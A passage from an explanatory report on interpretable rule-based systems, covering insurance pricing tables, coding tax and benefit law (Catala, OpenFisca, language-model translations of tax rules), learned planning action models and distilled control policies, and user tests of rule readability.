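| Medium risk | 0.106 | 0.101 |
| High risk | 0.361 | 0.519 |

The high-risk profile is a 72-year-old in a densely populated part of Corsica with a very bad claims record. The table predicts 30 percent fewer claims for this driver than the black box does. If the black box were right and the average claim were €2,000, a premium based on the table would be €316 too low. The table did slightly underestimate claims among the riskiest French customers as a group.

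Averaging can also hide an effect completely. Suppose a powerful engine raises the claim rate of young drivers by 0.04 and lowers that of older drivers by 0.04, and the portfolio has equal numbers of both. The average effect is zero, so step 3 puts all engines in one bin. In Henckaerts and colleagues' method, step 4 considers only attributes kept in step 3, so the table omits the combination of age and engine power.

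To detect such losses, an actuary can sort customers by the ratio of the black-box premium to the table premium, divide them into five equal groups, and compare each group's claims with both premiums. If claims in the first and last groups are closer to the black-box premiums, the table has lost real differences in risk. In the 2019 study, this test compared the boosted trees with the ordinary GLM. The boosted premiums averaged 78 percent of the GLM's in the first group and 130 percent in the last, while actual claims came to 84 and 121 percent of the GLM premiums. The differences were real, but the boosted premiums overstated them. To find the missing combination, the actuary can repeat step 2 separately for young and older drivers and check whether the curves differ in shape.

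Conversion can also expose a factor that the insurer needs to remove. Anyone reading the new Belgian table can see that it includes the policyholder's sex, which insurers in the European Union have not been allowed to use in prices since December 2012. An insurer that removes sex from the table should then refit the other factors and check whether they have taken over part of its effect.

A newer approach is to train an interpretable model directly. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) trains a small neural network for each attribute and for selected pairs of attributes, then combines their outputs into a prediction. The method can force an attribute's effect on the prediction to be smooth, or to move in only one direction so that, for example, a worse claims record never lowers the premium. The model predicted better than GLMs and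 black boxes in most of the paper's tests. An insurer that must file a table would still have to convert this additive model into one.

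## Tax, benefits and compliance: turning written law into code

A legislature has already written the rules a tax office applies, so the office's task is to turn that text into code without changing its meaning. An insurer, by contrast, has to estimate from past claims how much more a young driver costs. If a tax office learned its rules from past decisions, it would also learn the mistakes in them. For example, a model trained on the relief payments made during the Covid-19 pandemic would have scored best by repeating the errors of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) reports that nearly one million Americans received the wrong payment, or none, because the IRS had programmed the rules incorrectly.

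Nearly all the rules in this field are hand-written. Some researchers instead learn rules from decided cases or computer logs, and others have language models draft rules from the legal text.

### A tax break with exceptions

Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their home keep some of the profit tax-free. Merigoux and colleagues use it to introduce Catala, a programming language they designed for statutes. The first paragraphs amount to this:

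- **General rule.** Up to $250,000 of the profit is tax-free if the seller owned the home and used it as a main residence for at least two of the five years before the sale.
- **Couples.** The limit is $500,000 on a joint tax return if either spouse meets the ownership condition, both meet the residence condition, and neither has used the tax break in the past two years. Other couples add up the limits they would have if they were unmarried.
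- **Repeat sellers.** Nobody gets the tax break who used it for another sale in the past two years.
- **Widowed sellers.** The $500,000 limit still applies for two years after a spouse's death if the couple qualified for it just before.

A lawyer and a programmer can encode this in four steps:

1. List the facts that the rules need, such as the profit, the periods of ownership and residence, and the date of any earlier sale. The statute never lists them in one place.
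2. Next to the general rule, write "limit = $250,000".
3. Next to the paragraph on couples, write "exception: limit = $500,000", with its three conditions. The general rule stays as it is.
4. Do the same for the other paragraphs, and state which exception has priority if two can apply at once.

The third step relies on default logic. Logicians write a default as a : b / c, which means "if a is true and nothing known contradicts b, conclude c". Here a is "the seller meets the general conditions", b is "no exception applies" and c is "the limit is $250,000". The program checks the exceptions first. If one applies, its value replaces the general one; otherwise the general value stands. If two apply and neither has priority, the program stops and reports a conflict.

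| Sellers with a profit of $400,000 | Limit | Taxable profit |
|---|---|---|
| Single owner who lived there for three years | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Couple who both lived there for three years | $500,000 | $0 |
| Couple of whom one lived there for only a year | $250,000 + $0 | $150,000 |
| Widow who sells 18 months after her husband's death, when both had lived there for three years | $500,000 | $0 |

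A new fact can reverse a result. If the couple in the second row turn out to have used the tax break on another house last year, the program withdraws its conclusion and the whole $400,000 becomes taxable. An ordinary program can express the same rules, but it has to test the most specific case first, which reverses the statute's order. Each new exception then means rewriting the chain of conditions.

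### From the British Nationality Act to today's systems

The best-known early program of this kind worked out whether someone was a British citizen. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of the 1981 act into the logic language Prolog. Their program asked the user for facts, such as where a person's father was born, and could show which rules led to its answer. They wrote every rule by hand and never meant it to become a working system.

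Exceptions caused Sergot and colleagues trouble because Prolog treats whatever it can't prove as false. This works for most exceptions, since the general rule normally applies to a person unless an exception is known to cover them. But the act also makes an abandoned newborn a citizen unless someone shows that the parents didn't qualify. If nobody knows who the parents are, Prolog can't prove that they qualified, so it concludes that they didn't and refuses citizenship to an infant who is entitled to it under the act. The team avoided this by having the program ask the user about the parents' status, and only after someone had identified both parents.

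Governments and banks now run much larger rule systems, and people write almost all of their rules too:

| System | Who writes the rules | Status | Anything learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, the French tax authority's own language | the authority's staff | deployed for income tax | no |
| Catala | lawyers and programmers in pairs | proofs of concept with two French agencies | no |
| OpenFisca | French officials and researchers, later teams in other countries | deployed in benefit calculators and policy simulations | no |
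| RegelSpraak | the Dutch tax administration | deployed | no |
| US tax software | companies, volunteers and the IRS | deployed | no |
| Rule engines in banks | business analysts | deployed | sometimes the thresholds |

Rules written in code can still be unreadable. *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) puts the main French income tax program, written in a language called M, at 100,000 lines, and the agency that pays family benefits has 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a language from 1959. *Catala* (2022), published in the French computing society's bulletin, prints one formula from the tax program and remarks that only the person who wrote it could tell which article of law it stands for.

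Merigoux and two colleagues reported in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021) that the tax authority was moving its production system to Mlang, their new compiler for M. The project archived its public code in January 2026, which could mean that the authority dropped the compiler or took it in-house. Catala is at an earlier stage. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) describes the project's work with the tax authority and the family benefits agency as two proofs of concept.

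OpenFisca, which began in France in 2011, stores each tax or benefit as a short Python formula, with dated tables for the amounts. Public websites have used it to estimate which benefits a household can claim, and the French National Assembly uses it to estimate the effects of amendments. These estimates don't bind the agency that pays. RegelSpraak is a restricted form of Dutch that a lawyer can read and a computer can run. It has more legal weight than OpenFisca because the Dutch tax administration uses it to calculate real assessments.

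American taxpayers mostly rely on commercial tax software, whose rules are private. The IRS ran its own free service, Direct File, in the 2024 and 2025 filing seasons. It cost $16 million and took more than two years to build, according to *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026).

Banks keep their rules in commercial engines such as IBM's Operational Decision Manager or in free ones such as Drools. These rules determine, for example, who may open an account and which payments need a money-laundering check. Many are written as decision tables, and the analyst chooses whether the engine reports an error, takes the first row or takes the highest-priority row when two rows match. Banks often adjust the thresholds in money-laundering rules by looking at which past alerts led to further action. This is a modest form of learning, since a person chooses the condition and only the threshold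 comes from data.

### Rules induced from past decisions

The clearest success in learning rules from decided cases was in predicting judges' decisions. Martin and colleagues (2004) built a decision tree for each justice of the US Supreme Court from 628 earlier cases, using only six general facts, such as the type of petitioner and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. In the term that began in 2002, the trees correctly predicted 75 percent of the outcomes, while a panel of legal experts correctly predicted 59 percent. But no court could apply these trees as law, because a ruling's political direction is not a legal ground for overturning it.

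An older experiment shows that even near-perfect accuracy is weak evidence that a learner has found the legal rule. Bench-Capon (1993) invented a benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital, with six conditions, and generated cases from it. Neural networks trained on these cases got about 99 percent of new cases right without having learned all six conditions. This can happen whenever a condition is rarely the only reason for refusal. If it is the only reason in one case out of a hundred, a learner that misses it will still be 99 percent accurate, but it will wrongly pay the claimant in every such case. A rule learner can make the same mistake, but a lawyer could see from its rules that the condition was missing.

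Access logs record which employees asked for which files or systems and whether they got them, so a company can use them to recover a policy that nobody wrote down. In a set of such records that Amazon released in 2013, managers had approved about 94 percent of the requests, so a rule that approved everything would have been about 94 percent accurate. Logs also contain only a fraction of the possible requests. Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin (2018) showed that earlier methods learned rules that granted too much access as a result, and that the usual tests didn't detect this. They proposed a score that penalises a rule for granting permissions that the log doesn't support.

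Newer learners can induce rules with exceptions directly. Rader and Russo (2025), in *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*, describe two, ILASP and FastLAS. Both produce programs in which a statement counts as false until there is evidence for it. Rader and Russo also find that such systems need hand-written background knowledge and tight limits on the rules they may consider. For a statute, most of that background would be the statute itself. In France, learned rules also face a legal obstacle, because a constitutional ruling bars algorithms that revise their own rules from fully automated administrative decisions.

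### Language models that draft the rules

A language model can translate a statute into rules, which a separate program then applies. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* tested this on 100 invented taxpayers and nine sections of the US tax code that people had edited to remove ambiguity. The models either answered directly, wrote both the law and the facts in Prolog, or translated only the facts and used a human-written Prolog version of the law. In the third approach, they also received five similar cases with correct translations.

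| | Direct answer | Model writes law and facts | Model writes facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 right, 52 wrong | 39 right, 31 wrong, 30 unanswered | 87 right, 8 wrong, 5 unanswered |
| o3 | 56 right, 44 wrong | 75 right, 15 wrong, 10 unanswered | 81 right, 13 wrong, 6 unanswered |
| GPT-5 | 76 right, 24 wrong | 53 right, 13 wrong, 34 unanswered | 86 right, 9 wrong, 5 unanswered |

A case counts as unanswered if the Prolog program failed to run. GPT-5 got fewer cases right, but also fewer wrong, when it wrote the law itself than when it answered directly. The hand-written law helped all three of these models, GPT-4.1 most of all, but DeepSeek-R1, also in the study, got only 40 cases right with it, compared with 74 when it answered directly. When GPT-4.1 answered only if its direct answer matched the one based on the hand-written law, it gave 47 right answers and no wrong ones.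 With so few answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 6 percent.

The paper estimates that GPT-5 with hand-written law would cost an average of $15.78 per tax return in penalties, overpaid tax and referrals to an expert, compared with an average of $270 for filing today. However, its formula assigns no cost to an underpayment of up to $5,000, even though the treasury would lose that money.

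Those models date from 2025. Han and colleagues tested newer ones on a different text, the forms and instructions that the IRS gives to taxpayers. Each line of a form, or cell, becomes one function. A model first writes all the functions in one pass. It then runs them on a few completed tax returns and repairs what is wrong, either by revising the whole program or by rewriting only the cells that disagree. The table gives the share of new returns for 2025 in which every cell was right:

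| | One pass | Revising the whole program | Rewriting wrong cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without writing code, GPT-6 got 66 percent of tax returns right, even when it could search the web. The comparison with the table is approximate because, judging by the percentages, this test used 50 returns and the table covers 40.

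An error in one cell can make many returns wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 got 89 percent of the cells right in one pass but only about half of the returns. On the 2024 forms, GPT-5.5 got the refund line wrong, so every return with a refund was wrong. Trying to fix a program can also make it less accurate. Revising the whole 2024 program lowered GPT-6's score from 100 to 86 percent and Claude Opus 5.5's from 92 to 76 percent.

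The forms are easier to work from than the statute because the IRS has already settled most questions of interpretation and written the result as line-by-line arithmetic for ordinary taxpayers. A perfect score on forms is good evidence that the best models can replace much of the programming, but little evidence of how they would handle a new law for which no agency had yet written instructions.

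Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a check of this kind for company policies, called Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025. A language model turns an uploaded document, such as a leave policy, into variables and logical rules that people can edit. When a chatbot later answers a customer, a language model translates the question and answer into the same variables. A solver then reports whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or depends on facts that the customer hasn't given.

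AWS advertises a verification accuracy of up to 99 percent. Its researchers (Bayless and colleagues, 2025) report soundness above 99 percent, which means that the system almost never marks an invalid answer as valid. Both figures come from AWS itself. A very sound checker can still fail to confirm many correct answers, so a buyer should test for both kinds of error on its own policy and questions. The solver also checks answers against the extracted rules, not the original document. If the policy grants leave after "at least" a year of service and the extracted rule requires more than a year, the solver will reject a correct answer about someone who has served exactly one year.

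### How a translation goes wrong

Some legal words have no fixed boundary, which legal theorists call open texture. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles. The British Nationality Act contains such terms, including "good character" and "reasonable excuse". Sergot and colleagues let their program for the Act give qualified answers, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They could also have added rules of thumb from earlier cases, but those would not have covered every new case. If a program needs a plain yes or no, the official who fills in the form has to decide whether the term applies, so two offices running the same code can treat similar people differently.

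When the law leaves a detail unspecified, whoever writes the code has to choose one. The act doesn't give the date on which an abandoned infant becomes a citizen, so Sergot and colleagues chose the day someone finds the child. For section 121, the Catala program counts two years as 730 days. A Treasury regulation allows this, but the statute doesn't mention it, so a coder who read only the statute would be guessing.

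Code generated by a language model contains such choices too. Han and colleagues print part of a generated program that limits the deduction for state and local taxes. By law, the limit depends on modified adjusted gross income, which adds back certain foreign earnings. The program uses the unmodified figure, so it can set the limit too high for some Americans who work abroad. Only a short comment in the code indicates the substitution. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a similar choice to average people's yearly income produced unlawful debts on a national scale.

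**Amendments.** The same program sets the limit for 2025 at $40,000, minus 30 percent of any income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. Someone with an income of $550,000 can deduct up to $25,000. For 2026, the law raises the $40,000 to $40,400 and the $500,000 to $505,000, so that person's limit becomes $26,900. If nobody updates the program, it will keep running and give a plausible amount that is $1,900 too low. Court rulings are harder to track because they can change what a provision means without changing its text. COHUBICOL's *Catala*, a review by a research project on computational law, warns that this could make upkeep expensive. It adds that the people who write the code usually have no authority to settle what the law means.

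The coded rules for section 121 use dates of residence as inputs, but establishing those facts can require judgement. If the seller had two homes, someone must first decide which was the main one, because the program can't. An auditor who checks only the code won't catch a mistake in that decision.

### Tests that catch the errors

Lawyers usually test the program by working out cases by hand and comparing their answers with the program's. The most useful cases lie exactly on a boundary. One of Merigoux's slides contains a simplified version of section 121 that requires more than two years of residence, although the statute accepts exactly two. The Catala code on a later slide is correct. Testing a case with exactly two years of residence would expose the error, which would probably go unnoticed in tests of a hundred typical sellers.

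It helps to measure how much of the program the cases reach. In Han and colleagues' study, the returns used for repair touched over 90 percent of the cells but only 44 percent of the branches, the alternative paths within them. The test returns reached 73 percent of the branches, so the perfect scores don't cover the other 27 percent. The expected answers may also come from existing software rather than from the law. Mlang passed all of the French tax authority's private tests, but MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler* points out that its public tests only show agreement with the authority's software. That software could itself misapply the law.

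A lawyer and a programmer can also review the code together, checking it against the text of the law. For French housing benefits, Merigoux's team collected 106 pages of law and wrote 7,000 lines of Catala. This took 50 hours of paired work and another 120 hours of legal research and programming. The team also found errors in the government's order, which gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47 and left out a table. The government corrected both in July 2022. Merigoux and colleagues also found a bug in the official program for family benefits. The method works only if lawyers can read the code. The evidence that they can is encouraging but thin, since COHUBICOL mentions only an informal test with 18 law students.

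Solvers can search for errors that nobody thought to test. An SMT solver takes a set of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. A tester can use it to look for a household to which two rules assign different amounts, or one that would end up with less money after earning a euro more. In *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* (2020), Merigoux and two colleagues used one to derive general properties of the French income tax. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) applies the idea to the US tax code. A language model drafts Prolog rules, and running them detects contradictions more reliably than asking the model. When a contradiction appears, a lawyer still has to find out whether it comes from the statute or from its translation into code.

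A solver or proof checker can also compare two translations of the same text. Han and colleagues picked 50 cells at random and compared Claude Opus 5.5's code with code that people had written. An AI agent proved that the two versions always give the same result for 43 cells, and it found inputs on which they differ for the other seven. The model's code was wrong in six of these, and the human code was wrong in the seventh because it used $400,000 for widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

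## Planning and machine control: learning action rules and policies

A planning program finds a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal, such as getting crates to the right warehouses. It needs a planning model, which lists each action's preconditions (facts that must hold beforehand) and effects (facts it changes). Programmers usually write these models in a notation called PDDL. As in tax law, people write nearly all the models in use, but algorithms can also learn them from records of past actions.

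### Learning to load a crate

Suppose someone has recorded the facts before and after two successful loads:

| | Before load 1 | After load 1 | Before load 2 | After load 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at the dock | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Crate at the dock | yes | no | yes | no |
| Crate in the truck | no | yes | no | yes |
| Truck empty | yes | no | no | no |

Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, describe an algorithm called SAM that starts with every conceivable precondition and no effects. These preconditions include both "truck empty" and "truck not empty", so at first no plan can use the action. For each observation, SAM then does two things:

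1. It deletes every precondition that was false before the action, since the action worked without it.
2. It adds every change between before and after to the effects.

After the first load, "truck empty" is still a precondition. The second load removes it, which leaves this model:

load(crate, truck, place)
- preconditions: truck at place, crate at place, crate not in truck
- effects: crate in truck, crate not at place, truck not empty

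The third precondition is redundant because a crate at the dock is never in the truck. For the same reason, no observation can rule that precondition out. The model uses placeholders instead of names, so it applies to any crate, truck and place.

### Why the plans work, and what that costs

Any plan made with this model will work in reality, for two reasons. First, SAM never deletes a real precondition, because every real precondition held before every successful load. Second, if SAM misses a real effect, the fact that loading makes true must already have been true before every observed load, so SAM keeps it as a precondition. For example, if loading switches on an alarm, but the alarm was already on before both observed loads, the model requires the alarm to be on before loading and correctly predicts that it will be on afterwards.

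The proof assumes that the records contain every relevant fact without errors, that an action always has the same effects, and that the preconditions are a plain list joined by "and". Juba and colleagues consider these assumptions realistic for video games and for warehouses built for robots.

SAM's models are safe but may be too cautious to solve some problems. The number of recorded plans that is enough to keep this risk low is

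m = (2 × ln 3 × k + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of new problems that the model may fail to solve, δ is the chance that it does worse than that, and k is the number of ways the facts can apply to the actions' objects. The 3 is there because a model can list each fact as true, list it as false or leave it out, and the 2 covers preconditions and effects. With ε and δ at 5 percent, Juba and colleagues get 324 plans for a small delivery model with k = 6. Counting the package's own location as well makes k = 8 and the number 412. These are worst-case figures. On twelve standard test domains, SAM found the exact model from one or two plans.

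SAM needs more data when actions involve quantities. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) extends SAM to quantities by allowing only values within the region that the observations span. If the observed loads weighed between 200 and 800 kilograms, no plan will include a 900-kilogram load. In Depots, a test domain about moving crates, the learned actions were usable in at most 36 percent of the states tested, even after 70 recorded plans. In another domain, every recorded truck had carried something, so the learned model did not allow trucks to drive empty.

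Mordoch and colleagues compared their method with PlanMiner, a learner without the guarantee. PlanMiner's actions were usable in all the Depots states, and its models solved more problems there and in several other domains. But all its plans in a sailing domain, and 75 percent in a farming domain, contained a step that was impossible in reality. The safe models produced no such plans and solved more problems than PlanMiner's in four domains, so caution doesn't always reduce the number of problems solved.

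An action's effects are harder to learn when they depend on the situation. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) extends the guarantee to such effects, but the number of hypotheses grows quickly. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) reports that on one puzzle the method generated 637,000 hypotheses when an effect could have up to three conditions.

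Two older methods do not guarantee safety. ARMS, from 2007, searches for a compact model that explains the recorded plans, and Juba and colleagues point out that the result can be too strict or too loose. LOCM needs only the sequence of actions, without any facts about the situations in between. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, call it a heuristic whose scope is unclear. Their earlier algorithm, SIFT, also learns from actions alone, and they proved that it finds a correct model if the records are varied enough. SIFT tests possible facts for consistency with the records. One such fact could be "the robot is at *c*", which becomes true when the robot moves to *c* and false when it moves away.

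### Planners in use

The best-documented planner in current use runs on NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. It decides when the rover wakes, sleeps and heats its motors, and it revises the schedule when an activity fails or takes more or less time than expected. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the planner took over on 5 October 2023 and had carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days by 25 September 2025. Operators can mark activities as optional, to run only if there is spare energy. In a sample of about 300 days, 96 percent of the optional activities ran, which added about 7.7 percent to the rover's work.

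The planner's model appears to be entirely hand-written. Heating times come from a table. The plan format described by JPL (2025), the laboratory that operates the rover, has fields for earliest and latest start times and for dependencies between activities. The engineers used data from earlier runs to develop a formula that predicted how long each rescheduling would take. According to Chien, they left it out because the gain didn't justify the extra software and testing.

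Other well-known planners have hand-written models too:

| Planner | Task | Status | Action model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | controlling the Deep Space 1 probe | experiment in 1999 | hand-written |
| MAPGEN | daily plans for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity | deployed from 2004 | hand-written |
| CASPER | scheduling observations on the Earth Observing-1 satellite | deployed until 2017 | hand-written |
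| DART | US military transport, first in the 1990–91 Gulf crisis | deployed | hand-written |
| PARC's printer planner | routing paper through modular printers | prototypes | hand-written |

There seems to be no published case of a planner in routine use whose action rules were learned from data. A likely reason is that the engineers who design a rover or a printer already know what its parts do.

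Language models have recently done some of the planning. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that on 8 and 10 December 2025 the rover followed waypoints chosen by vision-language models, which take both images and text. The models produced a route rather than reusable rules. The two drives covered 456 metres. *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* reports that the team first tested the commands on a detailed simulation of the rover.

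### Trees distilled from neural controllers

Machines that must react many times a second usually follow a policy, which maps each situation directly to an action. Neural networks learn good policies by trial and error, and a tree can then learn to imitate the network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, do this with an algorithm called VIPER:

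1. Let the network control the machine, and record each situation and the network's action.
2. Give each situation a weight equal to the expected score after the best action minus the expected score after the worst. If a wrong move would lose the game, the weight is large.
3. Train a tree on a sample drawn according to these weights.
4. Let the tree control the machine, record what the network would have done in each situation, and return to step 2.
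5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

The fourth step matters because a tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network would never have reached.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What Bastani and colleagues proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | the pole stays up for ten steps, in a simplified model of the physics |
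| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | the repaired tree never loses |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | small changes to five sampled situations don't change the action |
| Running with a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | nothing |

The simplified Pong tree played perfectly in simulation, but the attempt to prove it correct revealed that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree, reran the check and proved in under five seconds that no losing case remained. They could not have repaired a neural network this way. For Atari Pong, checking one situation took under three seconds with the tree. With a network, the checks that finished took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and one was still running after an hour. Tools for verifying networks have improved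 since then.

A computer can check a tree even if no person can follow it. The three-node tree contains a single test, but the one for the half-cheetah is far too large to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this problem about VIPER's deep trees in general. Limiting the size lowers the score on tasks with complicated movement. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees capped at a size of 1,024 nearly matched the networks on most small tasks, but they scored 5,023 on the half-cheetah, compared with 8,898 for the network, and 1,815 on a walking robot, compared with 3,917.

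### Heating, wind and power

An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, trained decision trees to set the heating and cooling in a simulated office building, using January weather from two American cities. The tree for Pittsburgh had 1,199 nodes and the one for Tucson 3,291. A program worked out which temperatures could lead to each leaf, then checked that the target temperature was above the room's when the room was too cold and below it when the room was too warm. In the Tucson tree, 88 leaves broke the rule for cold rooms, and the program corrected them. This proves that the controller always sets the target in the right direction, but not that the room becomes comfortable.

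An and colleagues could only estimate from samples how likely a comfortable room is to stay comfortable, and the estimate was about 95 percent for each 15-minute step. If the steps were independent, a room would have only a 19 percent chance of staying comfortable for eight hours (0.95³²), though real failures probably cluster in certain weather.

An and colleagues report energy savings 68.4 percent higher than those of the best earlier method. This figure is the average of a 15 percent gain in Pittsburgh and a 121 percent gain in Tucson, where the earlier method had saved little. The gain in total energy saved across both cities is 37 percent.

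Newer studies also rely on simulation. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) uses data from a Belgian offshore wind farm, which pays a charge when its output differs from the promised amount. A neural controller cut these charges by 93 percent, and a readable controller distilled from it cut them by 82 percent. The readable controller also beat a distilled decision tree and the simple price threshold that operators often use. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that, on a small simulated power grid, two tree-based models matched or beat the neural network they were distilled from. However, one of the two was a random forest, which is itself a black box.

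### ACAS X: a table too large to read

ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Standards bodies in the United States and Europe approved a version for airliners in 2018 to succeed a system with hand-written rules. To build it, engineers wrote a model of how aircraft are likely to move and set penalties for outcomes such as a collision or a needless alarm. A computer then calculated the expected penalty of each instruction for millions of combinations of relative height, climb rates and time remaining. In flight, the system looks up the nearest entries in the resulting table, blends them and gives the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

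Although anyone can look up an entry in the ACAS X table, the table as a whole is unreadable, and an entry doesn't show why one instruction is rated better than another. ACAS X is therefore inspectable but not symbolic, even in the broad sense that includes scorecards. It also isn't learned in the usual way, since its numbers come from the engineers' model and penalties, not directly from past encounters.

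Researchers can still verify parts of the table. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues proved the conditions under which an instruction avoids a collision, compared them with an early version of the table, and found situations where its advice was unsafe.

### Language models that write planning models

The best language models can now translate classical planning problems from English into PDDL with few errors. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came close to a perfect score on most classical test sets. In PDDL 2.1, which adds quantities and time, their output usually passed the practical checks but often differed in structure from the correct problem, so a planner can find a valid plan for a problem other than the one intended.

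Translating only the goal is easier. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 or earlier on goals that video game testers had written informally. All six translated more than 92 percent of the goals correctly, and the best translated 96 percent correctly.

Smaller language models often fail to write a complete planning model. With the system in *PDDLCoder* (2026), the share of runs that produced valid PDDL ranged from 92.5 percent for a Gemma model to 6.6 percent for Llama 4 Scout. A planning model can be written in valid PDDL, or have a high average score, and still be wrong. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), which tests how well language models repair faulty planning models, notes that a repair has to pass every test because one remaining error can still spoil a plan.

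A language model can also write a program that solves every problem of a given type. *GenePlan* (2026) improves such programs over many generations. Its success rate fell severely when meaningful names in the PDDL were replaced with arbitrary ones. However, it used GPT-4o, an old model, and newer models could still solve problems with arbitrary names in Benterki and colleagues' tests.

### Plans that work only on paper

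A planning model can be logically sound and still omit something that matters. Suppose each load uses a tenth of a forklift's battery, but nobody recorded the battery's charge. SAM would learn the same loading rule as before, and a plan with twelve loads would pass every check against the model, but the forklift would stop after the tenth. SAM's guarantee holds only if the records contain every relevant fact.

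A wrong effect can cause the same kind of failure. In one of Mordoch and colleagues' tests, refuelling an aircraft fills its tank, but PlanMiner learned that it adds a full tank to whatever is left. If a 1,000-litre tank had 400 litres left, the model would predict 1,400 litres after refuelling, so a planner could schedule a flight that needs 1,200.

Perception is also a problem. Even Bastani and colleagues' Atari tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which another program had extracted from the screen. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) argues that the usual training records contain information that a real machine could not perceive. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) presents a method that learns from images with parts of the scene hidden, but tests it on puzzles and simple block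 worlds, and the first image in each sequence is always complete.

A tree has to approximate the smooth curves of continuous movement with steps, which is why the running and walking tasks needed so many leaves. Proofs about continuous movement are also weaker, because they often rely on simplified physics. For instance, the proof for the pole on a cart replaces the real equations with linear ones that are accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

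The practical remedy is to compare the model's predictions with what happens and plan again when they differ. Perseverance's operators on Earth used to assume the worst case when they estimated heating times. The onboard planner can measure the temperature, start heating later if the rover is warmer than expected, and reschedule the rest of the day.

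## Checking that people can read, correct and contest the rules

A rule list that its developers find obvious may still confuse the loan officer who applies it or an applicant refused under it. Anyone who calls a model readable should therefore test that claim on the people who will use the model. In experiments, short rules have helped people predict a model's output but have not reliably helped them notice its mistakes, and a longer rule made people worse at the task it was meant to teach.

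### A reading test for the loan rules

The three-line list for home equity loans shows what such a test could look like. Line 1 approves applicants who owe at most 60 percent of their credit limit and have a long, clean record. Line 2 approves those who owe at most 40 percent and have had no credit inquiry for 24 months, and line 3 refuses everyone else. Loan officers, or people like the applicants, would do four tasks with the list in front of them:

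1. Predict the result for a new case. An applicant owes 35 percent of her limit, has had no inquiry for three years and missed a payment last month. Many readers will expect a refusal, but line 2 approves her because it ignores missed payments. Other cases should lie exactly on a threshold.
2. Find a planted error. Half the readers get a copy in which line 1 requires debt of "at least" 60 percent. The rest get the correct list, since otherwise a reader who called every list faulty would get full marks.
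3. Say what would reverse a refusal. A full answer gives every route to approval with its thresholds, since a reader who looks only at line 1 will miss the one through line 2.
4. Edit a rule safely. The reader must make the list refuse everyone with a delinquency in the past 12 months and change nothing else. Adding a fourth line does nothing, because line 3 has already decided every remaining case. The condition belongs in line 2. A computer can mark the answer by running both versions on past applications and listing everyone whose result changed.

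Tests with few readers give only rough results. If 27 of 30 readers get a task right, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 73 to 98 percent. A comparison group that sees the model's outputs but not its rules shows whether the rules helped.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

The largest experiments of this kind are the four in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), in which a total of 3,800 people estimated what New York apartments had sold for. They had help from a formula that used two or eight inputs and was either visible or hidden. The two-input formula started from a fixed value and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

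In the first two experiments, people who could see the two-input formula were the best at predicting its output. But they followed that output no more closely than other people followed the output of the hidden eight-input formula. Following either formula would have improved people's estimates of ordinary apartments.

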